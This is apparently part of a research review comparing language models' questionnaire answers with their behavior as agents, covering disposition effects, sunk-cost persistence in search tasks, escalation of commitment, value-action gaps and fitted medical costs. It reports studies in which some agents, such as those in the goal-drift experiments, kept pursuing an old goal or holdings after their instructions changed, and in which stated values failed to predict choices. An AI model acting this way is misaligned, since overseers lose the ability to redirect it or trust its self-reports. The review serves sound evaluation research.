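In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine as a rich person with $10,000 and as a poor person with $50. The prompt told the rich person to avoid unnecessary risk and the poor person to take calculated risks. The model played an average of 1.1 rounds as the rich person and 37.4 as the poor person. Dubedy attributes the difference to poor people taking risks because they see themselves as already losing, but the instructions alone could explain it.

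The model also rated the risk in every round. In the role of the poor person, it tended to bet less when it rated the risk higher (a correlation of −0.41). This is reasonable, though Dubedy regards it as an inconsistency. The model gave each rating in the same response as its bet, so the ratings are not a separate questionnaire that could have predicted the bets.

### One-shot questions about winners and losers

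Questionnaire results on the disposition effect differ more from one another than from the small effect in Ouyang and Sui's simulated markets. On average, the models in the 2024 benchmark preferred to sell the asset that had lost value, which is the reverse of the disposition effect. Yee and Koh found almost no disposition effect in four models, including GPT-4o, but their baseline prompt may have suppressed it by describing an analytical investor who decides by expected value.

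In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) described to GPT-4o a portfolio of cash and ten shares bought at 300, gave the current price, and asked whether to buy or sell. GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 trials when the shares were in profit and the price was at a record high, but in only 10 of 100 when the shares were at a loss and the price was at a record low.

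The purchase price was the price at the start of the described history, so every gain was also a rise in the market. A model that buys after falls and sells after rises would give the same answers without using the purchase price. The prompt stated no underlying value for the share, so the model had little besides past prices on which to base its decision.

Hashimoto and colleagues also come closest to testing one model in both settings. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same one-shot questions and, in a separate simulation, decided whether to buy or sell for up to five of the 1,000 traders in a market. Fixed rules set the size and price of its orders. In the questions, it chose to sell in 84 of 100 trials when it had a profit but the price was below its peak, and in 26 of 100 when it had a loss and the price was at a record low. In one market run, 74% of its orders at new record highs were sales,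 compared with 50% of its orders overall.

The tendency has the same direction in the model's answers and its market actions, which gives some support to the claim that it appears in both. But the market results group orders by how close the price was to its record, without separating gains from losses on the agent's own purchases. Results from one model also can't support a claim about differences between models.

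The other trading and betting experiments above did not compare agents' behavior with their answers to a separate questionnaire on the same bias. Yee and Koh used their questionnaire estimates as inputs to the formulas that traders followed in a simulated market. When the estimates came from prompts describing trend-following investors, the market produced price patterns like those in real markets. But the language models did none of the trading, so the simulation assumes that they would trade in line with their questionnaire answers.

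## Agents that continue what they have begun

A purchase price is one small piece of a trading agent's history. In a long task, an agent's context holds much more, including all its queries, its tool calls and the reasons it gave. An agent that stays on a course because those earlier steps are in its context shows a form of status quo bias that only an episode can produce.

In one of Xiao and Yu's fictional search tasks, the agent has to find out which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory's delegation, Dagny Hollman led that delegation and served as curator, Hollman left in 1951 to start an organization in Harrowgate, and a founding record gives its name, Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail runs from the organizing committee through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, but it does not lead to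 the answer.

Suppose an agent has run ten searches on the organizing committee and now runs an eleventh. This is persistence, whatever the reason, and it may be sensible if the committee still looks like the best lead. It is sunk-cost reasoning if the agent continues because of the effort it put into the first ten searches, which it can't recover. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after it has started to fail, and the classic experiment found it strongest in people who had made the original choice themselves.

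*OdysseyArena* (2026) manually examined 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 13 of them, the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. An agent can persist in this way without considering the effort or resources it has already used.

### Opening a page or rewriting the query

In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "inertia bias" to mean an agent's tendency to become less objective when it judges the results of its own earlier action. Their benchmark isolates the agent's decision to open a page or write a new query after a web search returns titles and snippets. An agent that had searched for the Norwick organizing committee would face this choice when a page about Ilsa Kalvane appeared in its results.

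The researchers built the benchmark by having Qwen3-Max write factual questions with search queries, then running the queries on Google. Three people labeled the results from the snippets alone. The benchmark includes only the cases on which all three agreed. In 245 of these, the snippets were clearly irrelevant, so the right move was a new query. In the other 209, at least one page looked worth opening.

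Each model saw the same search results in two versions. In one, the results followed a search call in the model's own turn. In the other, they appeared as reference material, with no sign that the model had searched for them. The table shows how often models correctly chose a new query when the results were irrelevant. Its last column comes from a separate filter, described below.

| Model | Own search | Reference material | Separate filter |
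|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 82% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Max | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 72% |

Presenting the search as the model's own lowered these rates by 14 to 39 percentage points. It also made models open pages more often when the results were relevant, which was correct: they did so in 95% to 100% of cases, compared with 86% to 97% for reference material. The history may therefore make models readier to open any page, without making them worse at recognizing a relevant one. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates the two:

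d′ = z(share of relevant results opened) − z(share of irrelevant results opened)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, d′ is about 2.4 in both versions, so only its readiness to open pages changed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, d′ falls from about 2.1 to 1.6, so it also became worse at telling the cases apart. These values are rough because the models opened nearly every relevant page.

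The gap does not show that ownership itself matters. Qwen3-Max wrote the queries, so every other model's "own" search was one Qwen3-Max had written, placed in that model's turn. Qwen3-Max itself had one of the smallest gaps, at 15 points. The versions also differ in format, and a search call followed by results may be a familiar cue to open a page. Zhang and colleagues found that 18 surface features of the results, such as snippet length, could not predict which cases changed between versions, so the content of the results is an unlikely explanation, but the format is still a possible one.

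Their remedy is a filter that evaluates search results in a fresh context containing only the task, the query and the results. All six models rejected irrelevant results more often with this filter than when the context included their own search, and they still opened a page in at least 91% of the cases where they should have.

The benefit to a complete agent was smaller. GPT-4o correctly answered 61.8% of the 165 questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, when the agent included the filter and a similar module for checking answers. Without the filter it correctly answered 59.4%, a difference of four questions. On a subset of 50 questions, a filter that shared the agent's history reduced the average number of searches from 9.8 to 8.9, while the isolated filter reduced it to 7.6. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from isolating the filter.

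Training can also nearly remove the gap. After Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on decisions of this kind, it chose a new query for 67% of irrelevant results when they came from its own search and 69% when they were presented as reference material.

### Ten steps down a dead end

Xiao and Yu tested a longer history. Before the agent's first live step, they put up to ten searches along the dead-end trail in its context, with the results their search tool returns for them. The agent could then make 12 calls of its own to search for or open documents. They counted the agent as having switched trails if at least one of its live searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

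A long history could reduce switching just by being long. The researchers therefore also used a neutral history of ten searches in the same format and of nearly the same length, about people and organizations on neither trail. If p₀, p_N and p_D are the switch rates with no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history, then

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first term on the right is the effect of having any history, and the second is the additional effect of the dead end. For Qwen3-Next, the rates were 100%, 87% and 23.5%, so 13 points of the 76.5-point drop came from having a history and 63.5 from the dead end.

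The other eight models always switched when they had no history or a neutral one. After the dead-end history, seven of them switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often, and MiniMax M2.5 still switched every time. The content of a history can therefore change what an agent does next, but most models usually left the dead end.

Sunk-cost reasoning is only one possible reason for an agent to stay on the committee trail. After the prefilled searches, a user message asked the agent to continue investigating from where it had left off, so it may have been following instructions. It may also have reached Meridian Analytics and taken that for the answer. Qwen3-Next's switch rate had already dropped sharply after two dead-end steps, when it had very little to lose by changing direction.

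If agents continue in order to justify their own choices, they should switch more readily when someone else did the earlier work. Xiao and Yu rewrote the steps as notes and attributed them either to the agent or to a previous assistant. They detected no difference in any of ten models, and in eight they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. For Qwen3-Next, the estimate was 8 points less switching after someone else's notes, the opposite of the predicted direction.

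This seems to conflict with the large gaps in the benchmark on opening pages, but Zhang and colleagues changed both the apparent author and the format, while Xiao and Yu changed only the attribution. Models may respond to tool calls in their own turns, whoever made them, and hardly respond to a statement about who did the work, which would explain both results. Testing this would require varying format and attribution separately in the same task.

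### Searching, opening and answering

A wrong step can harm an agent's work at different stages. The dead-end history affected the queries. Putting the wrong candidate's document first led some models to leave the right document unopened, while others opened it and still answered wrongly.

Wrong suggestions from a user also had effects at different stages of a run. Xiao and Yu had the user name a wrong answer, say they were unsure and ask the agent to check. The table shows, in percentage points, how much this lowered the shares of runs that found evidence for the right answer, that opened it and that answered correctly.

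| Model | Found the evidence | Opened it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.2 |

The two GPT models went wrong when they wrote their search queries. GPT-5.6 Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its queries, up from 14% without a suggestion, and the keyword search returned documents that supported that name. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing evidence but often did not open it. The last three models mostly opened it but still answered wrongly. No loss of accuracy was detected in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

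Stating a hypothesis before searching did not detectably reduce any agent's accuracy. The only significant change was in GLM-5, whose accuracy rose by 9.5 points. However, the hypotheses were about fictional people, so the agents had no evidence for them and may have found them easy to abandon.

An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 40 points. The same instruction made MiniMax M2.5 open more of the opposing evidence but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points.

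### When the agent did the work itself

Prefilled histories may not affect an agent in the same way as work it has done itself. Xiao and Yu therefore also had agents start without a history and made the first five searches favor the dead-end trail. From the sixth search on, the search tool worked normally.

| Model | Switched after prefilled dead end | Reached a sixth search on its own | Switched if it did |
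|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.3% | 38.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-Next | 23.5% | 12.5% | 96.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100.0% | 83.0% | 99.4% |

Qwen3-Next looks stuck after the prefilled history but flexible after its own work. However, only 25 of its 200 runs reached a sixth search, and those may have been the runs in which the model was most inclined to keep looking. This experiment had no neutral history for comparison, so it can't show how much the agents' own dead ends held them back.

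*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of real experience more cleanly. Six models completed a live task, such as scheduling an event, and then a similar one. In some runs, the researchers changed a detail of the tool between the two tasks without announcing it. For example, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests", and the tool accepted the old name but ignored it. Agents that had used the old version succeeded in only 49% of final tasks of this kind, even though they could see the new field listed. Agents without earlier experience nearly always succeeded.

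In other tests, the documentation left out what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents then succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with experience of the current version and 23% with experience of the old one. Xu and colleagues found that agents with experience, valid or not, consulted the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs.

The earlier task in these experiments had succeeded, so the agents had no losing investment to justify. They also copied details that the task left open, such as the format of a start time, which looks more like imitation than reasoning about what they had already invested.

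Xu and colleagues also compared agents' real experience with histories the researchers had written by hand. Agents succeeded 46% of the time after an outdated task they had done themselves, and 58% of the time after a hand-written one. The rate rose to 88% when the hand-written history included a step that checked the stored result, because the agents copied that step. A prefilled history can therefore make agents look more flexible than they are when continuing their own work.

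An agent can also continue with a goal after its instructions change. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a stock portfolio for profit over 15 steps, then edited the standing instructions to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although Sonnet usually did when it used extended reasoning. The edit came without a new message, so the models that failed may not have detected it.

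In another test, newer models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had built over 42 steps, first for low emissions and then nominally for profit. Most put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited, even though their instructions required them to use the whole budget. Their treatment of existing holdings resembles status quo bias. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in full. Most models did recover after a similar handover in a simulated emergency room, where agents prioritized patients in a queue, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

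Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents treat their earlier outputs as examples to imitate. As a model writes each word, it gives different weights, called attention, to earlier parts of its context. The researchers found that models attend unusually strongly to the same position in their previous responses. For example, when a model writes the tenth word of a new response, it draws on words around the tenth in older ones.

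They also tried deleting all but the latest round of the history whenever it reached 12 rounds. Compared with keeping the full history, this raised the average score on eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The improvement alone doesn't rule out sunk-cost reasoning, because deletion removes the record of past costs as well as the examples a model could imitate. But the attention pattern fits imitation better. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models' final answers closely resemble their previous responses, even when those were wrong, which also fits imitation better.

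### Escalation in a described company

Experiments on escalation vary who made the losing choice and what that person stands to lose. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted the classic experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model plays a financial executive who invests $10 million in one of two company divisions, learns how that division performed over five years, and then divides another $20 million between them. In some runs, a predecessor made the first investment. Other conditions change the model's role.

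| o4-mini's role when the chosen division was failing | Result |
|---|---|
| Executive who chose the division | Gave it 23% of the new money |
| Executive who inherited the choice | Gave it 26% |
| Adviser to a vice president who wants to reinvest | Never supported the plan |
| Vice president and assistant, in discussion | Escalated in 46% of runs |
| Two equal partners, in discussion | Escalated in 99% of runs |
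| Vice president with a personal stake | Gave it 69% of the money |

The first two roles are essentially forecasting exercises. The prompt supplies financial figures and asks the model to invest according to expected future earnings, so the sensible answer is fairly clear. Responsibility had a slight effect in the opposite direction from its effect in humans. The adviser's refusals are harder to interpret, because the adviser also supported moving money out of the failing division in only 12.6% of cases.

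The vice president in the last role has championed the division for over 20 years, holds stock options tied to it, fears losing the job, is getting divorced and has a child's tuition to pay. Such a person could have selfish reasons to support the division regardless of what the company had already spent. The model may also have been acting out the character it was given. Without a version that keeps the same business figures but leaves out the character, the experiment can't separate these explanations from sunk-cost reasoning.

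The most puzzling result is that two equal partners almost always escalated, although an executive working alone never gave its own failing choice more than 40% of the money. Perhaps both partners followed an early proposal once it was in the text of their discussion, while a vice president with the final word could more easily reject it. Barkett and colleagues did not test this, and they had no condition in which one model deliberated for as long as a pair. It is also unclear how much money the pairs gave to the failing division, because the averages reported for the two kinds of pair repeat the escalation rates and don't fit the overall average.

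All of these investments were hypothetical, so this report counts the results as questionnaire results. The executive who made both decisions had a record of its own first choice, but this did not lead it to escalate.

### What a question about past investment can capture

A typical sunk-cost vignette describes past investment in a sentence. Bose found that this sentence had an effect of at most 2 points on gpt-oss-120B, compared with about 35 in people. But the vignettes also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. An agent ten searches into the committee trail is told neither. It has to notice that the trail is failing and think of the delegation as an alternative, so the vignettes don't test the steps where an agent is likely to go wrong.

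Multi-step tasks can reveal persistence that a vignette might miss. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that GPT-5 stuck with its goals more than people did in a game designed to study sunk costs, and completed fewer of them as a result. Because GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B are different models, these results don't show that any single model's answers and actions disagree.

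Figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between questionnaire-style answers and agent behavior in the same models. Judging search results presented as reference material is close to answering a questionnaire. Across the six models in the table, the rate of rejecting irrelevant results in that version correlates at 0.93 with the rate when the search appears as the model's own, but has almost no correlation with how far the rate drops between the two versions. Results from the reference version therefore showed which models were better at rejecting bad results, but not which were most affected by their own apparent history. Both versions used the same items and recorded only one decision, so the correlation with behavior over a whole episode could be much lower.

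A questionnaire could match the agent's situation more closely by using its actual record. Researchers could pause a run after the tenth search, copy the context and ask the model whether it should stay on the committee trail. In a second copy, they could replace the record with a one-sentence summary and ask the same question. They could then resume the original run and compare its next search with both answers. If answers based on the full record predicted the next search and answers based on the summary did not, the problem would be the information that vignettes leave out. If neither predicted it, the problem would be relying on the model's answers at all, even when it has the full record.

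## Stated preferences against choices in concrete situations

A vignette about a mug gives the model a particular decision to make. Many questionnaires use more abstract questions, such as whether privacy matters more than creativity or how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm. Several studies compare a model's answers to such questions with its choices in particular cases. None of them measures status quo bias or the endowment effect, but if a model's general answers don't match even its choices in hypothetical cases, there is less reason to expect them to match its actions as an agent.

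### Stated values and described actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models on 56 values, such as equality, creativity and social power. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, including work and religion, to get 132 settings. For each value in each setting, each model first rated how much it agreed with the value. In a separate prompt, it chose between two first-person descriptions of behavior, one expressing the value and one opposing it. They averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task.

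The rating and the chosen behavior disagreed in 14% (GPT-4o) to 19% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) of the 7,392 cases. The study's main measure makes the gap look much larger. It is the F1 score, which here equals

F1 = 2R / (2R + M)

where R is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, and M is the number of mismatches. Cases in which the model endorsed the value both times don't count at all, although the models agreed in 70% to 80% of their responses. GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 score, 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo the lowest, 0.18, but their ratings and choices matched in 85% and 81% of cases.

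GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score does reflect a real difference between its ratings and its choices. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, it rejected a value and then chose the behavior that expressed it. Its figures imply that it rejected values in about a fifth of its ratings but chose the opposing behavior in only about 3% of cases, so its ratings would have poorly predicted when it would choose against a value.

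A language model wrote the descriptions, which may explain some mismatches. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 and judged 88% of the described actions correct, so the error rate is not far below the mismatch rate. In one mismatch, a model disagreed with social power at work in India but chose the description of someone who makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. A person could dislike power over others and still run a project that way.

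### General principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) started from principles instead of values, pairing each of 23 general questions on topics such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas with several concrete scenarios. One general question asks whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In its scenarios, a self-driving car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else. GPT-4.1 answered yes to the general question and chose to swerve when this would hit one person, but not when it would hit two.

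Gu and colleagues used ten paraphrases of each general question to estimate how often the model favored a principle, then counted how often its choices in the scenarios followed that principle. The absolute difference between the two shares averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle in 90% of its general answers and followed it in 53% of the scenarios would have a difference of 0.37.

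Random variation accounts for some of this difference. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of favoring a principle in any answer, general or concrete. With ten independent answers of each kind, the shares favoring the principle would still differ by about 0.18 on average, because absolute differences can't cancel out. Gu and colleagues also designed the scenarios to shift the model's choices, so the averages are weak evidence of how often ordinary situations would shift them.

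Their other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives more weight to choices that were rare in the general answers. If p and q are the shares favoring the principle in the general questions and the scenarios, it is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With natural logarithms, a fall from 90% to 50% gives 0.51 and a rise from 50% to 90% gives 0.37, although the absolute difference is 0.40 both times. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424. Gu and colleagues conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's. However, both measures use only answer frequencies, so neither can show what happened inside the model.

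The general questions and the scenarios may also not measure the same preference. Someone willing to sacrifice one person to save five may not be willing to sacrifice two. Another general question asks whether people in general put attractiveness above financial success when choosing partners, but its scenarios have the model choose a partner while playing a character, Peter or Kate. Nottingham, who later worked on a similar study, objects in a blog post to casting the model as Peter and to treating a forced choice between "she" and "he" for a nurse as a sign of gender bias.

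Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, make a more basic objection, arguing that Gu and colleagues compared two kinds of hypothetical answer. Gu and colleagues call the choices in their scenarios revealed preferences, but those choices had no real consequences, and the model had no good reason to expect any. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, models had to carry out the tasks they chose. The objection applies equally to Shen and colleagues' "actions", which are descriptions that a model picked from a pair. In this report's terms, both studies compare one questionnaire with another. They show that answers change with the level of detail, which is a reason to write vignettes that closely resemble the agent's task, but they don't show whether either kind of answer predicts what an agent does.

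### What a neutral option does to the gap

Gu and colleagues left a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, out of their comparison because it gave neutral responses to 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts asked for one of two answers. It did choose between the options in the scenarios. Whether such a model's statements and choices differ depends on how the researcher counts neutral responses.

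*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) directly compares stated preferences with choices in concrete situations in 24 models, using 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). To measure stated preferences, it has each model compare pairs of values, such as privacy and creativity, without context. To measure choices, it has the model imagine being an AI system in a situation such as monitoring a clinical trial and choose between two actions, each of which supports certain values. These choices have no consequences either.

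Both parts produce a ranking of the 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. They then varied whether the model could also answer "equal" or "it depends", and left those answers out of the rankings.

When models had to pick a side in both the stated-preference questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely from model to model. Allowing neutral answers only in the stated-preference questions raised the correlation substantially across models, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered it to around zero or below for many models.

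An invented example with three values shows how this can happen. When a model must choose between values in the abstract, it ranks truthfulness barely above privacy and both clearly above creativity. When it must choose in 300 dilemmas, 100 for each pair of values, it picks privacy over truthfulness in 60, privacy over creativity in 80, and truthfulness over creativity in 70. If the model may also answer "it depends", it does so in the abstract only for truthfulness and privacy, which then tie. In the dilemmas, it gives that answer in all but three unusual cases, where it picks creativity once over each of the other values and truthfulness once over privacy.

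| Neutral answers allowed | Stated ranking | Ranking from dilemmas | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither part | Truthfulness, privacy, creativity | Privacy, truthfulness, creativity | 0.50 |
| In the stated part | Truthfulness and privacy tied, then creativity | Privacy, truthfulness, creativity | 0.87 |
| In both parts | Truthfulness and privacy tied, then creativity | Creativity, truthfulness, privacy | −0.87 |

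The model's leaning on each question stays the same. Changing only which answers count turns a moderate correlation into a strong one, and then into a strongly negative one.

The real models gave neutral answers often enough for this to matter. In the stated part, the rate of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100%, and small Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that a neutral option in the stated part filters out weak preferences. Wording may also have contributed to the higher correlations. Their new questions asked which value should take priority when two conflict, as they do in all the dilemmas, while an example from the original set asks which is more important to uphold.

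The answer format also affects whether more capable models appear more consistent. Among the 16 models with a published general capability score, more capable models had more consistent rankings when only the stated part allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). When both parts forced a choice, the correlation was −0.2 and not significant.

Questionnaires predicted agents' behavior best in the most natural combination, where the questionnaire offered "no preference" but the agent's episode had to end in some outcome. A neutral answer about two products could therefore be useful, because it identifies the purchases where the agent's choice is most likely to depend on a default.

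Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap between stated values and choices by giving each model its own stated ranking as a strict order of priorities before it faced the dilemmas. A model that could follow its ranking should then have made choices closer to it. A few models improved, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models. Giving a model its stated values as instructions is therefore not a reliable way to make its choices match them.

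Chiu and colleagues report that value priorities inferred from models' choices in the dilemmas can predict risky behaviors, both in the dilemmas and in HarmBench, a separate test of how models respond to harmful requests. This result supports asking models about particular situations rather than about values in the abstract.

### Costs inferred from medical decisions

A ranking of values doesn't show how much more one matters than another. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of these trade-offs from models' medical decisions. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. Given a description of a patient, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

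A decision alone does not reveal the model's priorities. A model may rule out heart disease because it thinks the disease is unlikely or because it doesn't mind missing a case. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked in a separate prompt for the probability, p, that the patient had the condition. The expected costs of the three options are then:

- (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, for diagnosing the condition;
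- p × the cost of a missed case, for ruling it out;
- a fixed cost, for deferring.

Suppose p is 0.2 and the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. The expected penalty is then 0.8 for diagnosing, 1.0 for ruling out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the penalty for a missed case were only 2, ruling out would have an expected penalty of 0.4 and would be the best option. A researcher can infer the penalties from the model's decisions about many patients with different values of p. Yamin and colleagues did this with a logit model like the one for the road-safety budget, in which a higher expected penalty lowers an option's odds.

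The researchers also asked each model directly for the relative costs, once for the condition in general and once for particular patients. The table shows how often the model chose the lowest-cost option under each set of costs.

| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
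| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

The models' stated weights for the two types of error generally described their decisions poorly. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, compared with the weights that fitted their decisions.

The comparison favors the fitted costs, however, because Yamin and colleagues scored them on the same decisions used to estimate them. Some models also deferred almost every time in some tasks. A deferral cost near zero fits that behavior but reveals little about how the model weighs the two errors. A fairer test would fit the costs on some patients and predict decisions about others. Even with their advantage, the fitted costs matched fewer of Llama 4 Scout's decisions than the costs stated per patient did in three of the four tasks.

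The wording also makes the stated costs look less accurate as self-reports. The prompt asked what the relative costs should be, which is a question about good medicine rather than how the model decides. The model deferred by answering no when asked whether it could make a decision, so a deferral may have expressed doubt rather than a judgment that further tests were worth their cost. The decisions were also hypothetical, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

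The fitted costs also depended on the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues included a probability for the patient, the models deferred less, as if deferring had a higher cost, and their decisions became more consistent with a single set of costs. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the share of decisions that matched its fitted costs rose from 75% to 100% when the prompt included its own earlier estimate of the probability. Because the estimate came from the same model, the change suggests that the model did not fully use its own beliefs when deciding, or that seeing a number changed how it treated the question.

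Prompts that specified costs usually moved the fitted costs in the right direction, but often by too much or too little. For GPT-5, the cost ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. A developer who needed an agent to weigh errors in a particular way would have to check its decisions, not just whether it could repeat the instructions.

Fitting costs or utilities to a model's choices assumes that the choices are stable enough for such values to exist. Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* by checking whether models' choices obey the rules that a utility interpretation requires. The results broadly supported that interpretation, with two main weaknesses. Moving an option to another position in the menu could change its fitted value, and adding an asset that was worse in every respect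 could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. A simple logit model can't represent the second effect, because it assumes that the relative odds of choosing two options don't depend on what else is available. Fitted values may therefore not apply when an agent encounters the same options in a longer list.

### Allocation tasks and strategic games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) comes closer to comparing a questionnaire with an agent. The questionnaire side consists of 15 sets of allocation tasks, most of them established tests of how people share money or support environmental causes. In nearly all the tasks, the model makes one-shot choices about how to allocate tokens between itself and either another person or an environmental cause. No single task covers every preference,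 so the study combines the answers from all of them. The other side consists of three games of up to five rounds, in which each choice changes the situation in the next round. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

In the public goods game, two players each receive ten tokens per round and decide how many to contribute. If each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, contributing one leaves the player 0.4 tokens worse off but raises the pair's total by 0.4. In the second game, players contribute to avoid the risk of a shared loss, and in the third they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Choices in all three games also affect an environmental score, which the program reports but does not convert into tokens.

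Abels and colleagues describe preferences in both settings with one utility function:

U = (1/10) × {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE}

Here X is the model's own tokens, Y the other player's tokens and E the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e measure concern for tokens, inequality and the environment, with m + |q| + e = 1. A negative q means the model likes inequality. Altruism, a, is the share of m that goes to the other player's tokens, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For a model that cares only about tokens (m = 1), contributing one token in the example changes utility by −0.04 if a is 0, so the model should contribute nothing, and by +0.02 if a is 0.5, so it should contribute everything.

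Real choices are less consistent than that, so Abels and colleagues estimate decision noise separately from preference. Their main term for it is decision precision, written β. In a one-shot choice among K options, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = (1 − ε) × exp(βUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βUⱼ) + ε/K

where ε is the lapse rate, the chance that the model picks at random. If two options differ in utility by 0.2 and there are no lapses, a model with β = 10 chooses the better one 88% of the time, while a model with β = 1 does so 55% of the time. Both have the same preferences. A researcher who looked only at the percentages might conclude that the second model hardly cared which option it got.

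For the games, Abels and colleagues add parameters for limited planning, for discounting later rounds and for a tendency to repeat the previous action. This tendency resembles status quo bias because it makes the previous action more likely whatever its value. The allocation tasks can't measure it because a one-shot choice has no previous action.

When the models had no instructions about what to value, their choices in the allocation tasks suggested more concern for others and for the environment than their choices in the games did. In the allocation tasks, all three models gave about equal weight to their own tokens and the other person's, and a high weight to the environment. In every game, altruism was close to zero, and the environmental weight was lower than in the allocation tasks, often close to zero. Concern about inequality was near zero in both settings.

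Poor planning can't fully explain the difference. Abels and colleagues used the preferences and noise estimated from the allocation tasks to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. In all three games, every model earned more for itself than predicted.

Differences between the two settings may also explain why the models behaved differently in them. The partner in the games was a script whose rule was disclosed in the prompt, which may have given a model little reason to be generous. The environmental outcome in the games was a number, whereas the allocation tasks named a cause that an organization would support. If models respond to such details, their preferences may be consistent but depend on the recipient, which a single altruism parameter can't capture.

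The allocation tasks did better at tracking changes within a model. Abels and colleagues gave each model 23 sets of instructions with different priorities, such as caring only about its own payoff or only about the environment. The intended weights correlated at 0.83 with those estimated from the allocation tasks and at 0.87 to 0.92 with those estimated from the games. The instructions moved both measurements in broadly the same direction, which supports the within-model claim even though the levels differed without instructions. Three models are too few to show whether the allocation tasks would rank different models correctly.

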